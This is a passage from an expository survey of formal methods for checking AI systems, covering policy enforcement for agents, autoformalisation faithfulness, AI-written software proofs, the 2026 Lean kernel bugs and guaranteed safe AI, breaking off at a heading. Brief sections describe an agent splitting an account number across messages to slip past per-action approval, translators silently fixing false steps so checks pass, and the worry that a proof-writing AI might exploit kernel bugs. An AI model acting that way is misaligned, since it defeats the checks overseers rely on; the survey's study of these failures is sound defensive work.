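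Policies about the order of actions need temporal rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which converts such rules into logic and prevents the agent from generating an action that would break one. The paper reports complete conformance on several benchmarks, and language models can write the rules from a policy document. *VIGIL* (2026) has a language model fill in temporal templates using only the actions and other terms that appear in its inputs. If the model cannot tie a rule to those terms, it must mark the rule "Unsupported". That seems sensible for a phrase like "customer data" when the log doesn't record which data came from customers.

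Other groups use languages designed for access control. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language from Amazon for deciding whether to allow a request. One model drafts the rules and a critic reviews them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) examines the problem that approving each action separately may not be enough. For example, an agent could send half of an account number in one harmless-looking message and the other half in the next.

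*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges a weakness that all these systems share. A language model that translates a policy into formal rules may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition, and the software will then enforce the mistranslated policy exactly. An evaluation that scores an agent against the translated rules cannot detect these errors. *NOMOS* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring violations with separate, handwritten rules, 16 for an airline's policy and 11 for a shop's. The handwritten set was also incomplete at first, and the researchers added two of the shop's rules only after an audit.

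When a term is hard to define, a developer could let a language model decide each case, but *PROBE* (2026) gives reason for caution. Two of the researchers independently labelled 208 cases as violations or not, under four policies that need judgement, and disagreed on only one case. The AI judge agreed with them about as often as chance would predict, and every violation it reported under one critical policy was a false alarm. The policies were evidently clear enough for at least two people who knew the project well to apply, but the judge was not an adequate substitute for them.

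### How often formal statements miss the meaning

The best measurements of autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates text into a formal language, come from mathematics and programming, where the original meaning is unusually clear. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. A translation compiled if Lean accepted it as a well-formed statement. It counted as faithful if it also scored at least 9 out of 10 from each of two language models that compared it with the original. A GPT-5.2 agent that could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements and faithful translations for 57.7%. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the comparison, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong.

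Some of these errors are hard to spot. One textbook states that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, taking for granted that the matrices are invertible. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word copy, but it loses that assumption. Lean's library has to define an inverse for every matrix, so it uses the zero matrix when a matrix has none. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. One of the three reviewers gave this translation full marks.

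With error messages from Lean, GPT-5.2 wrote more faithful statements, but also more that compiled with the wrong meaning. An agent can remove an error message by changing what the statement means. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, 45 of them faithful. With error messages alone, it wrote 203 that compiled, 127 of them faithful, so the number that compiled with the wrong meaning rose from 9 to 76.

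Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote statements that compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, this time as the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements from each, compared with 20.7% of those it had written itself without tools. Other models reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to real errors. Undergraduate mathematics no longer seems to be the hard case, although nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the two newer models may have seen the textbooks in training. Research mathematics was still much harder in the tests that *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites. The best agent's statements in those tests compiled 61.8% of the time and matched the original meaning 11.2% of the time.

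An inspector also needs to know whether a translation keeps a false claim false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,179 correct solutions to mathematics problems into 12,784 steps. A language model altered each step slightly to make it false, and three other models judged 97.8% of these alterations successful. Eight AI systems then translated both versions into Lean, and a program tried to prove or refute each translation. If it could prove the translation of a false step, the AI system had silently corrected the mistake.

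One true step assumes that $3^x = 5$ and contains the number 45, which is changed to 51 to make a false version. A specialised translator called Kimina correctly treated x as a real number (about 1.46) in the true step, but treated it as a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, because $3^1 = 3$ and $3^2 = 9$, so the assumption never holds and any conclusion follows from it. Lean would correctly accept a proof of the translated statement, although the claim it was translated from is false.

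All four specialised translators in the study often made silent corrections. Goedel, which handled true steps best, generally made the most. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training such systems to produce correct Lean proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often. The method finds only some errors. For example, a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score, even though its output would not express the original steps.

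*LeanSide* (2026) found the same pattern in students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In a typical case, a student left out a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't fit. Lean does not allow such a product, so the system revised the statement until it compiled, which corrected the student's error. Anyone who uses autoformalisation to check an AI system's reasoning faces the same difficulty, because the incorrect steps are the ones that most need to be translated accurately.

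The customer-data rule also doesn't contain enough information to settle what it means. The same problem occurs in mathematics. Euclid's definition of an isosceles triangle excludes equilateral triangles, while many modern authors include them, so nobody can judge a translation of a statement about isosceles triangles without knowing which convention applies. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested whether AI judges detect that such information is missing. GPT-6 Astra did so 28.2% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 2.4% of the time, although both were right about 95% of the time or more when they had the full context. A model that translates a company's policy may well resolve an ambiguity without mentioning it.

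### Specifications for programs

Translating a description of a program is closer to writing rules for an agent. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 581 problems from a programming competition site. For each problem, an agent had to write a specification in Verus, a tool for proving that programs written in Rust meet their specifications. The specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. In one of the paper's examples, a program must find the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that requires only a position containing 20 would also accept the position of the last 20.

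The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and two other leading models of the time did so for 57.8% and 51.1%. Misunderstanding the problems was not the main cause of the errors, since GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems whose specification it got wrong.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write both a program's specification and the proof that the program meets it. They checked 13,716 files from 762 tasks, with a program, its specification and its proof in each file. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks: that the specification was not empty, that it gave the right result on sample inputs and outputs, and that Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. In one example, the program should return a shortest list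 from a collection. The specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection, so a program given [1, 2] and [3] could return [9] and still meet the specification.

The figure of 42.3% probably makes the specifications look worse than they were. A failed attempt to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ, and reviewers marked 36 of the 61 references they examined as possibly defective. After the researchers restored a missing guarantee in one reference, 10 of the 11 files that had not matched it proved equivalent to it.

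An inspector often has the opposite task of formally describing a system that already exists. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article from the operating-systems research society SIGOPS, describes SysMoBench, which tests how well language models do this. The language models receive the source code of eleven real systems and write a description of each in TLA+, a language for systems in which many things happen at once. To compare a description with the code, SysMoBench records the system as it runs, splits the record into single steps, and checks whether the description allows each step. Eleven language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on whether the descriptions had the properties they should.

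The language models tended to write down the textbook version of a system. ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, lets the servers elect a leader, and a new vote from a server replaces its old one. The model that Claude Sonnet wrote kept both votes, as many textbooks do, so it could reach vote counts that the real system never reaches. Someone who relied on it would be reasoning about a different program from the one that runs, which is the modelling gap again. The same team reports that its specialised agent, Specula, now gets full scores on these tasks for both agreement and properties. Those scores cover only behaviour that the recorded runs included.

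### When the text and the formal version differ

Even a correct formal proof can differ from the text that accompanies it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, together with a version in Lean (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two versions. One lemma in the manuscript bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in Lean needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is slightly weaker, and it is proved differently.

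The main theorem stands, because Lean checked a complete proof of it. What Lean did not check is the manuscript's own argument. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small experiment. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factors $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, whereas the right ones are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the right factors. (They also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation is, which a later section covers.)

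A mathematician can ignore the manuscript if they only want to know whether a theorem is true, but an inspector who wants to know why an AI system is safe also needs the explanation. Dougherty's warning about unchecked summaries of proofs applies to that explanation.

### Catching mistranslations

People can test a specification by giving it cases that it should reject. When Agarwal and colleagues tested only whether specifications for the competition problems accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex seemed to get 77% of them right. Its score fell to 58% when the tests also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the added cases came from competitors who had devised them to break one another's programs, and such people are good at finding cases that a specification doesn't cover.

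The same method works on the customer-data rule. A company could write four traces that clearly break it: one where approval arrives after the message, one where the manager approved a different recipient, one where the agent gave the approval itself, and one where the manager had withdrawn approval. The formula with **O** correctly rejects the first two but wrongly accepts the other two, so it needs more work. The company should also write traces that the rule ought to allow, because a formula that forbids every message would reject all four bad ones.

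A language model is a cheaper judge but a less reliable one. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. Judges also become less useful as translators improve. Suppose that a share e of the translations is wrong, and that the judge misses a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the good ones. Then the proportion of its rejections that are real errors is

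$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

Suppose a checker misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of rejections are real errors, but if 1% are wrong, only 8% of rejections are. A company with a very good translator would therefore spend nearly all its review time on false alarms.

Better feedback during translation helps too. *AutoCedar* (2026) derives the conditions a policy must meet from reviewed material and links each one to its source sentences. It then returns every failed check to the language model, with a counterexample if there is one, but doesn't let the model change those conditions. Its policies were equivalent to the reference in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policies directly. Jana and colleagues trained their system, AIProver, using checks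 on meaning as well as on Lean code. With AIProver added, the coding agent Claude Code preserved the meaning of 79.8% of research-level theorems in at least one of four attempts, up from 41.9% without it.

Translating the formal statement back into prose lets someone who cannot read logic compare it with the original. In LeanSide's results, only 4 of the 40 mistranslated steps involved an error in the translation back, which suggests that this direction is easier, but the results don't show how many mistakes a reader would catch. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) points out that no procedure can decide whether one ordinary text supports another. That comparison can be avoided by translating the new prose into logic again and having a program check whether the two formal versions are equivalent, although a translator that misreads "approval" the same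 way each time would still pass.

A person still has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. In a large project that could mean thousands of items. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that finds the ones a person needs to read. It starts from a theorem and follows everything the theorem's statement mentions, then everything those definitions use, and so on. It ignores whatever appears only in proofs, because Lean has checked those and they cannot change what the theorem means. In one project, which proves that a mathematical model of random motion exists, the main theorem depends on 227 items, of which a reviewer needs to read 14.

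Across three projects that consist mostly of proofs, the tool cut the number of items by 94% to 99% on average. In a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions, the average cut was only 27.3%, and a formal account of deception would probably resemble that project. These figures count items, and the remaining items may well take the longest to read. A reviewer using the tool also has to assume that the definitions in Lean's main library mean what the reviewer thinks they mean, which the zero matrix example shows is not always safe. The tool would at least direct the reviewer to a definition like `SafeSystem`, whose field `bounded` contained the conclusion, because the theorem's statement mentions that definition.

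## Machine-checked proofs about real software, and what they rest on

The software that blocks an agent's message until a manager approves it is an ordinary program, and a bug in it could let the message through without approval. People have known for decades how to prove that such programs work, but doing so was usually too expensive.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof in Isabelle that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years of expert work, including time spent on tools. That is about 435 lines of C per person-year, and a web browser has millions of lines. The proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions,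 work correctly.

In 2026, AI systems began to write such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use, for example to read images or unpack files.

### From a fuzz test to a statement about every input

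A fuzz test runs a program on many random or partly random inputs and reports any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Developers write a short piece of code, the entry point, that passes a string of bytes to the library, and the service supplies the bytes.

Fuzzing can miss a bug that only an unusual input triggers. Suppose a library crashes only when eight particular bytes have particular values. A random input has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of matching them, so at 1,000 inputs a second the average wait is about 585 million years. Fuzzers do better by favouring inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they still don't test every input.

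A fuzz test already implies a specification, though, which is that the program should not crash whatever the bytes are. Anthropic and Theorem turned this into a statement of roughly the form

$$\forall x\;\big[\,|x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{run}(B,x)\ \text{ends in a normal exit}\,\big].$$

Here $B$ is the compiled program, $x$ is a string of bytes, and $\mathrm{run}(B,x)$ is what happens in a model of the machine when $B$ receives $x$. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers put into their own code. The number of possible strings has more than 150 million digits.

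The compiled program is a list of instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. A model of a RISC-V processor describes the contents of its registers and memory, and defines how each instruction changes them. On a 64-bit processor, for example, adding $a$ and $b$ gives $(a+b) \bmod 2^{64}$. The model therefore includes the wrap-around that Bentley's proof of binary search left out. It also has to describe how Linux responds when the program makes a request for input or memory.

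A loop that adds up the $n$ bytes of an input shows how one proof can cover all these strings. The input starts at address $a$, and the loop reads address $a+i$ for $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, stopping when $i = n$. The proof shows by induction that $i$ is less than $n$ at every read, so the loop never reads outside the input. It also shows that $n - i$ shrinks on each pass, so the loop ends. If the programmer lets the loop run once too often, the proof fails at $i = n$, and whoever is writing the proof can see where to look for a bug.

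### What Claude proved and found

Claude proved the no-crash statement for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

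The total is about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, but it establishes much less about each program. The seL4 proof covers what the code is supposed to do, while the no-crash statement would be true even of a library that ignored its input and exited immediately.

OpenNET reports that along the way Claude found and drafted fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logical errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These may be the most immediately useful results, since people can check a bug report without trusting the tools that produced it. Keles (2026) makes this point about testing in general in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. He is fairly confident when somebody reports a bug in a system, and much less so when somebody says they have formally verified a system.

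Two further results covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. It also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. The proof can't show that this description is accurate, so the researchers also ran the interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation, on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two gave the same result for 99.95% of them, and the rest (about 850) were known edge cases.

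The no-crash proofs have several stated limits. They cover only code that the entry points reach, in single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget. They exclude faulty hardware and dynamic linking, in which a program loads part of its code from separate files when it starts. They also cover inputs only up to a limited size. The TimSort bug needed a list of more than 67 million items, which would have been too big for proofs like these to cover even at one byte per item.

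Where Claude had to fix a bug first, any proof applies to the repaired program, not to the copies people had already installed. Anthropic published the proofs for entry points that needed no changes, along with the specifications it could not prove, and invited others to check them. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying the environment a program runs in, draws on the published proofs.

### Moving to ordinary computers

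The proofs cover RISC-V versions of these libraries built with musl, a simpler C library than glibc, the usual one on Linux. Few people run the libraries on RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most use x86 or ARM processors and link dynamically to glibc. Compiling the same source code for another processor and linking it to another C library produces a different program, and a compiler bug could affect one version and not the other.

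Leip's team, from the security companies Zellic and V12, built a Lean model of ordinary 64-bit x86 programs. The function that compares two strings illustrates the extra work involved. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps. The version that glibc selected for the team's processor has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps, and glibc calls it before the program's main part begins.

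The team has published a proof about complete runs of a program built with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes the exact processor in the team's test machine, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. The theorem specifies how every run that reaches the program's main part must end. It also restricts what the program can do during glibc's start-up, but it doesn't rule out the program crashing or getting stuck there. A reader who saw only the words "formally verified" would probably not expect that exception.

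### Properties that already have a definition

Anthropic and Theorem did not have to settle what counts as a crash, and the libraries' developers had already written the entry points. Secrecy is harder to define, but cryptographers have already done most of that work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover the unmodified code as compiled for 64-bit ARM processors.

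One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after an intruder loses access. Cryptographers have standard mathematical definitions of both, which include what the intruder can do.

The system's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and the model of the processor. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. The trusted part is 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but it would still fill about 520 pages at 50 lines a page.

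Making proofs easier to produce helps immediately with properties such as not crashing. It would help with deception only after researchers agreed on a definition of "does not deceive", which they don't yet have. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Their company sells help with both, but the errors that AI systems make when writing specifications support their claim.

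For people who inspect AI systems, these proofs are most immediately useful for the ordinary software around a model. A company could now reasonably hope to prove that the compiled program controlling its outgoing messages never releases one without a matching approval. The proof would not establish whether "the bakery on Mill Street is behind with its payments" counts as customer data. A proof that the software running a language model never crashes would also reveal little about the text the model produces, because that depends on the weights, and proofs about weights remain out of reach for large networks.

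In an early example described by Tolmach and Klaus, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had the model Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the bug fixes but point out that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct. The proofs are about a formal model that an AI system wrote after reading the code, which may differ from the code itself. Proofs about compiled programs avoid this particular gap because the instructions in the proof are the ones the processor runs.

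### What a checked proof rests on

A person who accepts a machine-checked proof about software does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but still relies on four things:

- The kernel must reject every invalid proof.
- The axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, must not contradict one another. Li's false axiom about reward models would have let a user prove anything.
- The definitions in the theorem must mean what the reader thinks they mean.
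- The model of the machine must match the real processor and operating system.

A project may also rely on other tools. The Ethereum Foundation gives a similar list for a Lean verification of part of SP1, a system that produces short certificates that a RISC-V program ran correctly. RISC-V's maintainers describe the processor in a language called Sail, so the list includes the tool that translates this description into Lean. Another tool extracts SP1's own rules from its source code, and if that tool made a mistake, the Lean proof would be about the wrong rules.

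Users of a verified program that is written and run in Lean also rely on Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while the program runs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. According to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. The fuzzing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, and one was a buffer overflow in the runtime. This is good evidence for the proofs, and it also shows why users need to know what the proofs don't cover.

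Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties have been verified. Experts spent years on systems like seL4 and their reputations depended on the work, so readers could assume they had not chosen a trivial property. Other researchers reviewed the work and built on it, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software about a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine in that way.

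He also doubts that every kind of software has a single notion of correctness. A database has fairly exact rules, but a user interface depends partly on taste, so people can prove particular facts about it without proving that it is good. Much of what people want from an AI assistant seems closer to the user interface.

### The Lean kernel bugs of 2026

In July 2026, Lean's official kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar had produced using AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof relied on bugs in both the kernel and an independent checker called nanoda, which also accepted it.

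De Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported. He describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Kumar's proof also passed an older version of Nanoda, a second checker, which had an unrelated bug. That bug had been reported and fixed a week before the kernel bug was reported, so a second checker still gives protection, provided people keep both checkers up to date. Lean's release notes (2026) describe another kernel bug from the same month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

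In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), one of the creators of Isabelle, argues that the deeper problem is designs that put so much into the kernel and store every proof in full so that other programs can recheck it. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. Isabelle doesn't store such proofs by default and protects its theorems in another way, though Paulson notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

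Two days later, de Moura's report gave some evidence on the other side. OpenAI had lent the Lean developers an AI system specialised in security, which found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson's claim about past cases may still be true. But the mistakes suggest that independently written checkers tend to have different bugs, which is the main reason for using more than one.

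Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a kernel bug when it couldn't find a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to. The concern is still reasonable, because nobody reads a proof with millions of lines, and a system trained to get proofs accepted is rewarded equally for a valid proof and an invalid one that passes.

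Breitner responded by having the checker itself verified. Under his supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The proof gives every statement that con-leche accepts a meaning in set theory, so any contradiction it accepted would also be a contradiction in set theory. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) says that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Lean now comes with four extra kernels and a single command that runs them all. In November, the Lean community used con-leche on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

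This removes mistakes in con-leche's own code as a source of false theorems, but users still rely on Lean's official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and on the proof's assumption that the set theory is consistent. Gödel showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false theorem would now probably need matching faults in two separate sets of tools to be accepted.

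### Reading a claim that Lean has checked something

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Lean blog, Xena Project, Kevin Buzzard recommended questions to ask about the Riemann proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies them to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. It checks whether each file matches the text, compiles, uses only the stated axioms and passes a second kernel.

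Six kernels accepted all 26 files. But two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and Lean now listed an extra axiom for eight theorems because a proof they relied on had changed in its library. In thirteen places, the website's text overstated what the files proved. The kernels could not have caught these overstatements, since all the proofs were valid.

Buzzard's post gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and people would notice the mistake only when somebody tried to prove it.

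Sometimes the right statement is missing altogether. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it had. Even when the main statement matches, the Lean proof may differ from the written argument, as Bastounis and colleagues found for the Navier–Stokes equations.

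Anthropic's 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That same year, the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

The classification also shows how hard it can be to confirm that a formal statement matches the claim it is meant to express. It lists every finite simple group (the building blocks of all finite groups), including 26 "sporadic" ones that belong to no general family. Its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI system wrote, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that these definitions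 are right. If one definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it.

That reasoning doesn't apply to most safety properties, where a mistake in a definition often makes the theorem easier to prove, as it did with Li's condition about catastrophes. A successful proof is therefore little evidence that a definition of safety is right, and reviewers have to look for unsafe systems that satisfy it.

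## Proving safety against a model of the world

Proofs about compiled programs rely on a model of a processor, which engineers can describe in full because people designed it. To prove that an AI system won't hurt anyone, people also need a model of whatever the system affects, such as a power grid or a human body. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group the proposals for doing this under the name "guaranteed safe AI". These proposals share three parts:

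- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, a specification can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as `CorrectSort` does. With one, it can also cover what happens afterwards. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes the goal roughly as

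$$\text{for every } C \in I:\quad \Pr[\text{harm when the system runs in } C] \le p.$$

Here $C$ is one set of starting conditions, $I$ contains all the conditions people consider plausible, and $p$ is the highest risk they will accept. Unlike tests, such a bound also covers conditions that nobody tried.

### A battery controller

In an invented example, a controller charges a home battery, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance per year that the battery reaches 50 °C. In the world model, the battery warms to 45 °C once a day, and the controller then stops charging until the next day. Each minute after that, the temperature rises by one degree with probability 0.1 and falls by one degree with probability 0.9.

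To bound the risk, give each temperature $T$ the score $V(T) = 9^{\,T-50}$. The score is 1 at 50 °C and nine times smaller for each degree below that. One minute later, its average value is

$$0.1 \cdot 9V(T) + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9}V(T) = V(T),$$

so on average the score never rises. When charging stops, it is $9^{-5}$, or 1/59,049. If the battery had a greater chance than this of reaching 50 °C, where the score is 1, the average would have to rise. The risk is therefore at most 1/59,049 a day and 365/59,049, or 0.62%, a year, which meets the specification.

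Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and Dalrymple lists supermartingales among the certificates an AI system could search for. Finding one may be hard, but checking this one takes a line of arithmetic. If the controller is a neural network, someone must also prove that it stops charging at 45 °C regardless of its other inputs.

Now suppose the owner keeps the battery in a badly ventilated cupboard, where the chance of warming is 0.2 a minute instead of 0.1. The real risk is 1/1,024 a day, or about 30% a year, which is nearly fifty times the proved limit. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a battery that cools more reliably than this one.

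A more cautious model could assume only that the chance of warming never exceeds 0.2. Such a model is a sound over-approximation if it allows everything the real battery can do, and perhaps more. The score $4^{\,T-50}$ never rises on average for any chance up to 0.2, but with a cut-off at 45 °C it gives a yearly limit of 365/1,024, or 36%. To meet the specification, the controller has to lower the cut-off to 42 °C, which gives 365/65,536, or 0.56%. As a result, the battery charges less.

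Widening the range does not help with a cause the model leaves out, such as a switch that sticks and keeps the battery charging. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for this by assuming that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step. A system that provably meets its specification will then meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 per day, that lower bound is 96.4% over a year. Adding the remaining 3.6% to the proved 0.56% gives a total risk of up to about 4.1%. Most of that comes from $\varepsilon$, which is an estimate rather than a proved bound.

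Monitoring can catch some errors in the model. The original model predicts that the battery will warm in about 50 of 500 minutes of cooling, give or take 7, so 100 would be a clear warning that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want systems to run such checks during operation and to hand over to a trustworthy backup if the model looks wrong. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Neither measure gives warning of a switch that sticks without earlier signs.

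### Specifying harm, and the levels of assurance

Temperature is easy to specify because a sensor can measure it. Dalrymple gives an example of a specification for harm, which in simplified notation is

$$\Pr_{\omega}\big[\exists v:\ \mathrm{Harmed}(v,\text{AI},\omega) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v,\text{nothing},\omega)\big] < 10^{-4}.$$

The symbol $\omega$ stands for everything uncertain about the world, and $v$ for a person. The formula requires a chance below one in 10,000 that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Somebody still has to define "Harmed" in the language of the world model. Because the formula compares the system's behaviour with doing nothing, a controller that could easily have prevented a fire but let it burn does not break this rule.

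Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
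| Verifier (0 to 10) | No guarantee in numbers | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | A proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The battery proof would reach level 10 because it fits in a few lines, but its conclusion is still wrong because of the cupboard. A high level for one part doesn't make up for a mistake in another. A single system can also mix levels, for instance with a very rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

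### The claim that only proof is enough

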